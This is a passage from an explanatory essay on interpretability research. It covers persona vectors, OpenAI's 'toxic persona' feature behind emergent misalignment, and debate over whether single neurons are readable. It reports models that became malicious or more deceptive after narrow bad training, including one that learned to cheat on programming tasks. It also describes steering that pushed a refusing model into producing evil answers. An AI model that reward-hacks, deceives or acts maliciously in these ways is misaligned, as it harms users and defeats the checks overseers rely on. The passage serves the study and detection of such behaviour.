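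Persona vectors depend on judgements of behaviour from the start. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) treats a persona as a behavioural disposition and defines it by a written description and rules for scoring answers. *Persona Matters* (2026) kept an answer only if another language model gave it at least 50 out of 100 for showing the required trait and for making sense. A persona vector for "evil" therefore measures what the judging model, following a person's description, counts as evil. This method is no worse than doctors labelling patients before looking at their brains, but the vector can't correct a mistaken idea of the trait.

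Zeng and colleagues applied the method to 53 traits in two models. They called a trait natural if the model showed it strongly without steering, and steerable if it appeared only when they added the vector. Hyperbole, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up were among the traits that steering increased most. Six of 17 traits relevant to therapists were natural in both models, and a psychologist who had not seen the results judged all six desirable.

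The traits were classified as natural by scoring the models' answers, which didn't require looking inside the models. The vectors added information about how the models could be made to behave. One model refused to write evil answers, so the researchers had none from which to compute an average. They took a vector from a version with further training and added it to the original model, which then produced evil behaviour. Someone relying on the refusals might have concluded that the model was incapable of it.

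Persona vectors represent general traits, the third level. But a high score for malice in one answer may only mean that the model is writing a villain's dialogue. A researcher would have to measure the trait over many ordinary conversations to establish that it is a lasting disposition, as people do when they judge one another's character.

### The "toxic persona"

The best evidence that researchers can find something like a character inside a model comes from OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to give bad advice about car maintenance. The model also began to give criminal advice on other subjects, such as suggesting a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money.

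To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They compared the features' activity on 44 test questions before and after the bad training and selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. They then steered the model with each of these and kept the ten that changed its behaviour most.

One feature stood out because adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model malicious, and subtracting it from the badly trained versions made them behave better. The texts that activated it most were usually quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to imitate morally questionable characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthened the imitation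 because such characters would give that kind of advice.

The feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the others, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had ranked the features partly by how much they rose in nine of those misaligned models. The feature's use as an early warning is better evidence. It was already more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored zero on the test for misalignment. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, which scored zero on the same test but proved more deceptive on others.

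These results reach the first level, because the feature indicated that something was wrong, and the third, because it indicated what kind of character the model was imitating. It is less clear whether they reach the second. Different kinds of bad training activated different combinations of features, but no resulting pattern of misbehaviour matched the effects of any single feature.

Wang and colleagues knew what misbehaviour to look for, could easily provoke it, and had a copy of the model from just before the harmful training. A real inspector might lack these advantages. Edwin's pathologist would similarly learn a great deal from a copy of his brain made the day before his stroke. The researchers also used another language model to label malicious answers according to written rules, and checked a sample of its labels. The feature's connection with misbehaviour therefore depends on judgements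 about what the models wrote.

Later work supports the main finding. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. Steering with a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering the other way brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features and found stories about villains and domination. This makes it more likely that the features come from something general in human writing rather than a quirk of GPT-4o.

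### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because individual neurons, the basic units of a network, seemed to make no sense. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The standard view was that networks use the same neuron for unrelated concepts.

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued that describing the neuron as responding to "cats and cars" was mostly a misreading. He said it detects pointed shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. This is a good kind of evidence because "pointed shapes" correctly predicts cases that "cats and cars" does not.

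In 2023, Cammarata managed to interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. With newer AI tools, he found that about 70% of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning. In a more recent model, Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports his estimate that nearly 90% of these poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

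Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. This is a serious problem because a broad enough description can cover almost any set of examples. A stricter test would give someone the description and ask them to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to new inputs, including some chosen to mislead them.

Nanda also doubts that readable neurons would give a complete picture, because a harmful plan might depend on an unexpected combination of them. If a plan involves 20 poles, each with an independent 90% chance of being readable, the chance that all 20 are readable is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If we also count poles with two related jobs as readable, the chance rises to about 54%. These figures only illustrate the difficulty, because real neurons are not independent and an inspector might recognise a plan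 from some of its parts.

If Cammarata is mostly right, researchers have a much better dictionary of the concepts a model uses. They could use it to build better probes and might notice a troubling concept that nobody thought to look for. To reach the fourth level, they would still have to work out which propositions the model forms from those concepts and what attitude it takes to each.
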